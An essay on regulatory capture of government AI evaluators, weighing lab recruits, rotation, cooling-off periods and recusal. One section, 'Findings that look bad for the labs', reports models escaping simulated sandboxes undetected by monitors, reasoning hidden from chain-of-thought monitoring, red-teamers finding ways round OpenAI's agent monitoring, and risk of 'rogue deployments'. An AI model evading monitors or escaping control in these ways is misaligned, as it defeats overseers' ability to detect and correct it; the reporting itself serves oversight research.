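The centre also had little influence over the government's most important decisions about models that summer, and nobody had to act on the information it gathered. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall's office seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer describes the outcome as a contest among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

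By the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that the new arrangement will politicise the centre's decisions, or that its findings will be softened to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

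These events don't clearly amount to capture by the labs. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the industry sought the change, and the available reports don't show that any company asked for the order to stop publishing. OpenAI had publicly asked for a stronger centre the week before the order became known. A lab might ask for that because it wants good tests, or because it wants the endorsement Reich described. The order came from political officials. Industry may still have influenced it through them, as the oil companies may have done through Congress, since business leaders were among those competing for the president's attention.

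Evaluators are close to politicians in the UK as well as in Washington. The UK institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from an intelligence agency. Transformer counts these links as a strength because they help the institute's findings reach people who can use them. These links also give ministers an easy way to let staff know which findings would be unwelcome, though no report suggests that any minister has done so.

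## Whether evaluators from the labs share the labs' view

To find out whether evaluators who came from the labs have adopted the labs' framing, a researcher would first have to define that framing and decide where it would appear in the evaluators' work.

### What the labs' view would look like in practice

The British and American evaluators concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, and so do the labs' own safety policies. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of human skills as neglected AI risks, links current priorities in AI safety to company-led initiatives and technical research papers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. But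 the overlap between the risks that evaluators and labs focus on is weak evidence of influence, because a government would worry about biological weapons whether or not OpenAI did. It would be stronger evidence if evaluators stopped testing for a danger soon after the labs lost interest in it.

Evaluators also need a threshold, a level of ability at which they call a model dangerous. Since 2023 labs have published their own, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An evaluator who reports only whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold has let Anthropic decide what level of ability counts as dangerous.

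Evaluators may also treat voluntary access as normal and assume that a lab can release a model unless someone shows it to be dangerous. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where both arrangements mattered. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. AISI could not properly test the final version to check, but OpenAI released the model anyway. If the law had required proof of safety first, the unfinished test would have delayed the launch.

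This could have happened even if nobody at AISI shared OpenAI's view, because the institute has no power to delay a release. A study of evaluators' beliefs would therefore have to separate what they think from what they can do.

Any study of this question would also have to specify which lab's view it meant. A White House official complained in September 2026 that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Axios). That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved the core problems of aligning and monitoring its models. He called for voluntary slowdowns and for safety standards that outside auditors would enforce, the news site Forkast reported. Staff also disagree with their managers. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had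 come second to new products, and joined Anthropic.

People at the labs disagree so much about AI risk that an evaluator with almost any opinion on it could find someone at a lab who shared it. The labs are more alike in how they operate. In Britain and America, they have mostly decided for themselves whether to let the government test a model and when to release it. An evaluator who never questions that arrangement would be better evidence of a shared framing than one who worries about biological weapons.

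### Seventeen interviews and a hundred news stories

Researchers have done little work on capture in AI policy, and hardly any of it concerns evaluators. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study based on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly academics and think tank staff, plus one congressional staffer and one former staffer. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees looked at a table of ways industry might influence policy and picked out those they thought mattered most in AI.

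Experts brought up agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss) in 15 interviews, open advocacy in 13, industry's influence over academics in 10, and its control of information in 9. Some worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were in effect setting the agenda for regulation.

Status came up in seven interviews. One expert described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and praise "the builders", who supposedly know from experience that there is nothing to fear. But no one suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak thinks financial regulators identified with bankers. The group identity that experts did see was mostly loyalty to a political party.

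This is some evidence that identity was not a main channel of influence in early AI policy. It is much weaker evidence about evaluators, because the American institute was only a few months old and had not yet hired Paul Christiano, and the experts were mostly describing lobbyists and legislators. The experts could also see a lobbyist's dinner invitations more easily than an evaluator's sense of belonging. Most of them did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then, though one thought auditors were open to indirect influence because they speak at the same events as company staff.

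The former congressional staffer said that giving congressional offices more technical experts sometimes makes those offices less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the experts bring the industry's outlook with them, or because they can tell which proposals wouldn't work.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and searched 100 news articles for them. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Ten were cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

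One item on their list, "government adopting industry framing", comes close to cognitive capture. But a news story can show only that an official repeated a company's argument, which might have been a good one. The list is also so broad that it counts a company's disregard for copyright or privacy law as capture, even if no regulator has become more lenient. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, so 89 out of 100 is not a rate of capture.

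Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI evaluators by career background, like the one Kubic and colleagues made of the SEC's accountants. Claims about whether former lab staff are softer on the labs therefore rely on evidence from other professions.

### From a job at a lab to a softer judgement

The worry about recruits from the labs depends on three premises: that people who leave a lab for government still identify with it, that the labs' prestige and the evaluators' need for access sustain that attachment, and that the attachment changes their judgement.

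The Dutch survey of financial supervisors gives the first premise mild support, since those who had worked longer in finance identified slightly more with the industry. The usual reply is that people who leave a lab may be its critics. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI supported an Illinois law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. Brundage is therefore unlikely to regard voluntary access as the normal arrangement.

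Critics like Brundage show that people can work at a lab without becoming loyal to it. But they don't show what the typical recruit is like, because people who leave quietly and on good terms attract less attention. A researcher may also resign because her lab spends too little on safety and still agree with her old managers about which risks matter and who should set the thresholds. Leike, for example, criticized OpenAI when he left but then joined a competing lab.

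Kwak's theory supports the second premise, because the labs have money and prestige and evaluators deal with their staff on almost every test. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf, who argues that AI is especially open to capture because innovation is rapid, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms.

Defenders of hiring from the labs can cite the gap in knowledge in their favour. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, as a Fortune article (2026) favouring independent oversight concedes. An evaluator who has never trained a large model has to ask the lab how to interpret what she sees, much as the New York Fed had to ask David Beim to explain swaps. A recruit from a lab can more often work it out for herself, and may know which questions the lab would prefer not to answer. So an outsider with no personal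 ties to a lab could depend more on its account than a recruit who has many.

The field's small size also makes career ties a poor guide to opinion. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had an affiliation with DeepMind. A large share of them had. But if even many of the critics have been affiliated with a lab, an evaluator will have trouble finding colleagues who have never depended on the labs' good opinion.

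These are good reasons for hiring lab staff despite the risk, but they don't make the risk smaller.

The third premise, that attachment changes judgement, has the least support in AI but some of the best support in other fields. The SEC's accountants are the clearest example of this effect, though attitudes seemed to matter little among the Australian nursing home inspectors.

AI testing might leave less room for leniency than either job, because a model either completes a hacking task or doesn't. But evaluators still choose which tasks to set, how hard to push the model, and how to describe the result. An evaluator who wanted to be lenient with a lab could report every number accurately and still leave readers less worried than they should be.

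### Independence and the charge of effective altruism

The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks examining individual evaluators misses the point. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems or study how to test them. The Forum had published an open letter about evaluators who would work inside the labs, a little like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The letter called for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies.

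Bak-Coleman doubts that many of the Forum's own members are independent. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluation groups, and staff move among the companies, charities and groups. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, a research centre at Georgetown University and a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how we would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and charities with ties to their investors had set up the groups that inspected them.

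He takes his standard from the conflict-of-interest policy of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The policy tells staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. This is a good test of whether the public should be expected to rely on an evaluator's word. It can't show whether a finding is correct, because an evaluator with many ties may be accurate and one with none may be incompetent.

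Much of Bak-Coleman's argument concerns private money, which matters less for government bodies funded mainly by taxes, but his concern about the movement of staff does apply to them. He also gives little weight to whether former lab employees have sold their shares, as some have, because he objects to the structure as a whole. That seems too strict. A researcher who still owns a large stake in Anthropic has a reason to protect its value that a former colleague without shares lacks, and an agency can check who owns shares.

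Curi's article gives the evaluators' side. Critics had pointed out that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier labs. It does accept free access to models, and tokens, the units in which labs charge for using them. AI companies and safety officials also told Axios that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well placed to judge what models can do.

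METR's reply addresses the accusation that someone in the investigator's household held a position at OpenAI during the investigation. It doesn't fully meet the reasonable-outsider test, which depends on how the tie looks to someone who knows none of the people involved. Such ties are common because the field is small, but an outsider may still trust the result less.

Some critics make nearly the opposite accusation, that evaluators belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think AI could cause human extinction, so evaluators under its influence would be expected to exaggerate hazards rather than play them down, as someone on the labs' side would. Kwak's three mechanisms could work just as well for a movement as for an industry, since people can identify with fellow believers, admire the movement's thinkers and live among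 its members. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would not cover this influence, because the definition requires an industry that pursues its own interest.

Both accusations could explain why evaluators concentrate on catastrophes and spend less time on addiction or lost skills, so that pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. We could find out which is right by counting the hazards evaluators miss and the false alarms they raise. Until someone does, both accusations deserve some suspicion, because people who dislike a regulator's conclusions are more likely to call it captured, as Yackee found at the Food and Drug Administration.

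### Findings that look bad for the labs

Evaluators with ties to the labs do publish uncomfortable results. AISI's announcement *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) discusses a common safeguard in which one AI model reads another's actions, and often its written reasoning, and tries to stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

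凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes. The report also describes a test in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

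The sandbox test offers a rare look at evaluators' discretion. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, and AISI left those runs out of its 45 percent figure. Counting them as failures would have lowered the figure to about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45). Leaving them out makes sense when measuring what a model could do if it were willing, but an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have led with the lower number.

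Still, OpenAI may not have minded the report much. Three weeks earlier, its own paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, had concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grew more intelligent. AISI also kept secret who had made another model, code-named DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. This secrecy may be ordinary confidentiality about an unreleased product, but it means outsiders can't hold every developer to account for its results. The institute's paper lists eight researchers without describing their careers, so it is evidence about a body with former lab staff among its leaders, but not about how those staff behave.

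METR's work is a useful comparison, although METR is not a government body. In October 2026 it reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor AI agents inside the company. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested the system for three weeks with deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

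A similar exercise at Anthropic had a milder result. In March, METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report. The difference might reflect the two systems, the testers or the time that had passed, so it would be rash to infer favouritism from it.

The most serious of these findings came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. According to a summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which of their private information METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

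These reports are good evidence against the idea that personal ties keep evaluators quiet, but weaker evidence against cultural capture, partly because the labs invited the testers in. A company that asks people to test its security expects them to find flaws, and it benefits when it can fix them. The findings also fit the views of many safety researchers inside the labs, so an evaluator could publish all of them and still share those researchers' framing. A finding that stopped a launch would be a harder test of whether evaluators think independently of the labs.

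Published findings also can't show what evaluators missed or toned down. METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its first projects with GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements and did not amount to meaningful oversight.

### When expertise outweighs leniency

Even if recruits from the labs are more lenient, they may still be the better choice. Suppose a model has 100 hazards. An outsider finds 60 percent of them and reports 95 percent of what she finds, leaving out a few that she judges too minor to mention. A recruit from a lab finds 80 percent but reports only 80 percent of those, because she gives the lab the benefit of the doubt more often. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any others:

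hazards reported = hazards found × share of them reported.

The outsider reports 57 hazards and the recruit 64, so the public learns more from the recruit even though she is more biased. They would be equal if the recruit reported 57 of the 80 hazards she finds, or about 71 percent. If she reported a smaller share, her leniency would outweigh her expertise, and the public would learn more from the outsider. The result depends just as much on her skill. If she found 70 hazards instead of 80 and reported the same share as before, she would report 56, one fewer than the outsider.

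The SEC study gives a rough idea of how lenient the recruit might be. In the researchers' 2024 summary, reviewers were about 30 percent less likely to catch an error when their former firm had audited the company. The comparison reviewers had mostly worked for similar firms, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap. If the recruit's reporting rate were 30 percent lower than the outsider's 95 percent, it would be 66.5 percent, below the break-even point.

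| Evaluator | Hazards found | Share reported | Hazards reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Recruit in the example | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| Recruit at the break-even point | 80 | 71.25% | 57 |
| Recruit judging her old lab, with a loss like the SEC's | 80 | 66.5% | 53 |
| Recruit judging another lab, with no loss | 80 | 95% | 76 |

The last two rows could describe the same person. If a recruit's bias is limited to her former employer, she could be the worst person to test that lab's models and the best to test other labs' models. If she has absorbed an outlook that all the labs share, she may be lenient with them all.

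Counting all hazards equally can also hide a failure to report the worst ones. Suppose ten of the 100 hazards are grave, meaning they could kill people. The outsider finds six of them and reports 5.7 on average. The recruit finds eight but reports only four, because she hesitates most over the accusations that would do the most damage. If she also reports 60 of the 72 minor hazards she finds, her total is 64. She would look better than the outsider on a simple count, while telling the public about fewer of the grave hazards.

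### A study that could settle it

Finding a hazard and reporting it are different steps, so a study would have to measure them separately. Researchers could prepare files like the ones evaluators work from, with test logs, transcripts and a developer's safety claims, and plant hazards in only some of them. The participants would be former lab staff and equally skilled people who had never worked at a lab. Each file would carry the name of the participant's old lab, another lab or no lab, chosen at random.

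Participants would first privately list everything that looked wrong, which would measure what they found. They would then write a report for a minister and recommend whether to delay the model's release, which would show what they passed on. Their reports on the clean files would show who raises false alarms. If participants also stated any ties to effective altruism, we could use the same data to test that charge.

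The researchers would also ask every participant how strongly they identify with the labs, using questions like those in the Dutch survey, and whether they hope to work at one, which the Australian study suggests is worth asking. To test framing, they could ask each participant which risks most need testing, then give the answers to coders who don't know the participants' backgrounds. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which coded six US Senate hearings for assumptions about AI that came from industry, offers a starting point.

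If evaluators recruited from labs were more lenient only on files that carried their old lab's name, the likely cause would be loyalty to that employer. If they were more lenient towards every lab, and on files that named no lab, that would suggest they had absorbed the labs' outlook. If only those who hoped to return were more lenient, the explanation would be material self-interest. If the recruits found more hazards than other evaluators and reported just as large a share of them, governments could worry much less about where their evaluators used to work.

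For the study to tell a reporting rate of 80 percent from the break-even rate of 71 percent, with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, researchers would need about 370 hazards that recruits had found in each group. Around 25 recruits could find that many if each reviewed files with 20 planted hazards. In practice the study would need more people, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. It would also need to compare each recruit's reporting across labs, which takes more files.

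People may be stricter when they know someone is studying them. A more basic problem is that researchers can only plant hazards they have thought of. If everyone in the field overlooks the same hazard, as FERC's commissioners and staff did in electricity markets, the files won't contain it. Doctors, teachers and fraud investigators could help by designing some of the files.

Real records would avoid both problems. Researchers could copy the SEC study by collecting weaknesses discovered after a model's release, then checking who was on the government team that tested the model and whether that team had found them. This would take a long time because there are only a few major releases each year. It would also work only if the agency had recorded who tested each model and what they reported, and had assigned testers partly at random. AISI could start doing both with its next model.

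## Safeguards that concern staff: rotation, cooling-off periods, recusal and professional identity

Governments can take precautions before anyone runs such a study, and many expert agencies already do. They limit how long an inspector stays with one company, which cases a recruit may handle, and where an official may work next. Agencies have rarely checked whether these rules make officials stricter. Often we know only that an agency adopted a rule, that its managers thought it helped, or that it made jobs harder to fill.

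### Living next to the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at nuclear power plants full time. Until 1978, its inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about 25 percent of their time at the plants, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A resident inspector can watch people work instead of reading their records afterwards. But she also sees the same managers every day for years, and Kwak's theory predicts that this will make her more lenient. Congress raised a similar concern in 1980.

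The NRC tries to keep its resident inspectors from becoming friends with plant employees outside work. Inspectors usually live in the communities around their plants, but the NRC (2022) discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any earlier ties to people there. The offshore inspectors in Lake Charles, by contrast, hunted and fished with the people they inspected.

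The NRC also limits how long a resident may stay at one plant. A newcomer has no friends there to protect and may notice problems that her predecessor had stopped seeing. But she has to learn the plant, and residents told GAO that this took them one to two years. The last column of this table is calculated with a learning period of 18 months.

| From | Longest stay | Main reason for the limit or change | Share of a full stay spent learning |
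|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | 3 years | Objectivity | 50% |
| 1981 | 5 years | Turnover, and no sign of lost objectivity | 30% |
| 1984 | No limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors | – |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look | 30% |
| 1998 | 7 years, as a pilot | Saving on moving costs | 21% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Unfilled posts | 15% |

Money and recruitment drove most of the changes. In the early 1980s the NRC did not enforce its own limit, because a move would have cost the average inspector about $7,700 and the agency feared resignations. In 2025 the commissioners decided to allow ten years because of "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). One of them blamed the rule that made inspectors move at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The NRC reported that seven resident offices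 were less than 90 percent staffed that year. The commissioners told their staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but did not mention objectivity.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the limit keeps inspectors objective. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, told the commissioners that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but gave no data. GAO had thought there were better methods. It noted that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, and that Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years, without forced moves, and knew of no case of lost objectivity. This is weak reassurance, because an agency that can't reliably detect lost objectivity will seldom find it, and GAO conceded that the NRC's methods for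 detecting it were limited.

The five-year limit may have affected few people. In November 1997 ordinary residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1, which suggests that most moved on well before the limit. In the previous fiscal year 39 inspectors, or 22 percent, left the programme, twice the share of three years earlier.

A long stay can also make an inspector better. Some resident inspectors told GAO that after a couple of years at a plant, they began to see patterns in isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems. So a longer posting could help an inspector find more hazards but also lead her to report a smaller share of them. A limit on postings that kept this share from falling would then reduce the number of hazards she finds.

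GAO suggested cheaper measures. The NRC could change a resident's supervisor every three years, have supervisors visit monthly instead of quarterly, and occasionally send residents to other plants for about two weeks. One resident explained that an inspector who checks a plant for cleanliness has to decide how clean is clean, and that seeing other plants helps. The NRC (2026) now requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, "to enhance objectivity". This could correct an inspector's framing as well as loosen her friendships, since it shows her that one company's normal practice isn't everyone's. No one has measured its effect either.

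NRC managers also watch inspectors at work to check their objectivity, which the NRC defines as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward the company. An earlier version of this guidance, reprinted by GAO, listed warning signs such as relying on the company's information without verifying it. It treated an inspector's use of "we" as trivial, though the Dutch survey counted saying "we" about the industry as a sign of identifying with it. The NRC's approach may be more useful to a manager, because attitudes were a poor guide to how tough the Australian nursing home inspectors were, whereas failing to verify information is itself a lapse in the inspection.

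### Changing the examiner or the auditor

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency in *Smiley*, limits how long one examiner may lead the team at a large bank, normally to five years. After a handover, the bank has to build a relationship with the new examiner, who has to learn a very complicated business. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of examiners' decisions before and after a handover.

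Veltrop and de Haan concluded from their survey that supervisors' attachment to the industry does not grow with time at the agency, so they saw no support for rotation. But rotation between banks is mostly meant to prevent attachment to one bank, which they did not measure. They also cite a warning that term limits can make officials more lenient, because those who must soon leave think about their reputation in the job market. That applies less to an examiner who is reassigned to another bank and keeps her government job.

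There is better evidence on auditors. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must leave that audit after five years and cannot return for another five. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied these rotations using data from the American audit regulator. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. They also found that audit hours fell and fees rose over a partner's tenure.

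Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, did find a benefit from rotation in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts before publication. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from someone new to the accounts, and also in the departing partner's last year. Fading loyalty can't explain the increase in the last year, because by then the partner had known the client longest. A more likely reason is that the partner knew a successor would soon read the files.

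If so, part of the benefit comes from the handover rather than from breaking up a friendship. An agency might get that part of the benefit by telling a supervisor well in advance who will take over her files and when. The results from auditors may not fully apply to bank examiners, who have no paying client to lose.

### Cooling-off periods after government

A cooling-off period at exit weakens the influence of a hoped-for job. If an official can't work for a company she oversees until a year or two after leaving, she has less to gain from pleasing it today.

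Tenekedjieva found that insurance commissioners who later joined the industry became stricter after their states tightened the rules on such moves. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared state utility commissioners in states with and without laws restricting these moves. Commissioners in states with such laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards, as legislators intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that pass these laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference, but this is some of the clearest evidence of the safeguard's drawbacks.

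Officials also change their behaviour to escape the rules. For a year after leaving, senior US federal officials may not lobby their old agency on anyone else's behalf, but for most of them this applies only above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) found that salaries bunched just below that threshold. In the agencies where the pattern was concentrated, they estimated that about a third of regulators gave up around 5 percent of their potential pay to stay under it. The restriction evidently matters to officials, but the salary threshold lets some of them avoid it.

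Japan adopted a different kind of exit rule after Fukushima. The old safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so an official there could expect to work later for people her decisions had annoyed. The 2012 law that set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred its staff, in principle, from transferring to the parts of government that promote nuclear energy. The rule does not restrict where staff come from. Nobody seems to have measured whether it made officials stricter.

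Exit rules can do little about an outlook that an official brought with her. Suppose two evaluators come from the same lab, and both think the lab's threshold for a dangerous model is sensible. One hopes to go back, while the other plans to stay in government until she retires. A two-year ban on returning might make the first less eager to please the lab, and even less inclined to believe what is convenient for her, but it gives the second no reason to reconsider the threshold.

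An exit ban might also harm an AI researcher's career more than a lawyer's or an accountant's. Frontier models change within months, so two years away from them could leave her expertise badly out of date. Some good candidates would probably refuse the job on those terms.

### Recusal and shareholdings

Recusal takes a person off a case when she may be loyal to a particular employer or has a financial stake in it. US ethics rules normally keep a federal employee out of a specific matter involving anyone she worked for in the past year if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, though her agency can make an exception. The period is two years if the old employer gave her an unusual payment of more than $10,000 as she left for government. A criminal law also forbids her to work on a matter that would affect shares owned by her, her spouse or her minor child, or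 a company with which she is negotiating a job.

British civil servants must declare shareholdings and other business interests that bear on their work, and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. For up to two years after they leave, they may need permission to take certain jobs.

The American one-year recusal period looks too short. At the SEC, reviewers were most likely to miss errors by clients of their old accounting firm during their first three to five years at the agency. If loyalty explains this, a five-year recusal would remove much of the effect with little loss of expertise, because a reviewer from Deloitte could swap cases with one from KPMG. The agency would catch about 32 of every 100 faulty statements that would otherwise have gone to a connected team, instead of 16 to 19. This is a projection from the researchers' results, and no agency seems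 to have tested such a rule.

AI evaluators could swap in the same way, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose a team of 12 includes three people from each of three labs and three who have never worked at one. If no one tests models from their former lab, nine people remain for each test. If six of the 12 came from OpenAI, only half the team could test its models, and the recused half would know the most about how OpenAI builds them.

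Assigning recruits to evaluate labs other than their former employers can't help if they have absorbed an outlook that all the labs share. It can also bias them against the lab they evaluate, since a former OpenAI researcher who still owns shares has a financial reason to be hard on Anthropic. Paul Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations avoids that problem, but loses far more expertise.

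A less restrictive rule lets people share what they know without deciding anything. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reports that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let guideline panel members with ties to a competing product's maker join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator from a lab could similarly explain the lab's methods to the team and leave the testing and the report to others. The team would still have most of her expertise, though it might also pick up her framing.

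### Paying more

Higher pay at an agency makes industry jobs less tempting and lets the agency hire people who could not otherwise afford to join. Congress has exempted the US bank regulators, and later the SEC, from the ordinary civil service pay scale for reasons like these.

The NRC tried a smaller version. From 1981 it paid resident inspectors three steps above the general scale, and from 1994 it could add relocation bonuses of 10 to 25 percent of salary. The share of inspectors leaving the programme still doubled by 1997, though more might have left without the extra money.

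An experiment in Mexico gives better evidence about who applies. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a government programme that advertised the same public job in different places at randomly assigned salaries. The higher salary attracted more able applicants who were no less motivated by public service, which answers the common objection that high pay attracts less public-spirited officials. The experiment did not measure leniency, and the jobs were in community development rather than regulation.

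Better pay could attract more candidates for AI evaluator jobs, including people who have never worked at a lab. It can't close the pay gap with frontier labs, because no government is likely to match their salaries and shares. It also doesn't change anyone's view of which risks matter.

### Giving evaluators a profession

Veltrop and de Haan have more confidence in professional identity. They recommend introductory and follow-up courses for supervisors and a professional group they can belong to. These are meant to give a former banker another group whose good opinion she wants, so that being lenient would lower her standing among her peers.

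The Dutch surveys and the study of port inspections both found less bias among people who identified strongly with their profession. But these studies compared people who already differed, and nobody seems to have tested whether supervisors randomly assigned to a course become stricter than the rest. Veltrop and de Haan also cite a 1979 study by William Berry, who found that state utility commissions with larger budgets and more stringent recruitment were less prone to capture. Budgets and recruitment are indirect measures of professionalism, however, and a larger budget helps a regulator in many other ways.

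The economics course for federal judges suggests that a few weeks of teaching can change what officials decide, and shows that the effect depends on who teaches. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked at a lab or alongside one, so a training course for evaluators could easily pass on the labs' framing along with the technique. Doctors, accident investigators or fraud examiners could teach part of the course, since they also must decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

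Training takes time that a short-staffed agency will want to spend on inspections. In the 1990s the NRC had so many vacancies that it often sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job. It then halved the training programme's staffing.

Government AI evaluators have no career track as long or settled as the one for nuclear inspectors. Their closest peers often work at the labs or at nonprofits that deal with the labs every week. Evaluators who identify strongly as testers of AI models might therefore see the labs' own testers as part of the same profession. A professional group would protect evaluators' independence only if its members saw their job as different from that of the labs' testers.

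### What AI evaluators have adopted

Nonprofit evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations by outside organisations. Under AEF-1, the system's developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

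AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out minimum terms for the independence of evaluators who work inside the labs: a lab should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. These terms concern organisations and money. The only term for individuals is that evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts, with no mention of former jobs.

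Joe Bak-Coleman, the critic of the Forum's claim to independence, focuses on the word "simultaneously" in the checklist question. Someone who left a lab last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. He points out that the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. This table compares the checklist question with the US rules for federal staff.

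| Evaluator's tie to the lab | AEF-1 checklist | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Asks about it | Forbid work on matters affecting the lab |
| Left six months ago | No specific question | Normally require recusal |
| Is negotiating a job there | No specific question | Require recusal |
| Left three years ago | No specific question | No general restriction |

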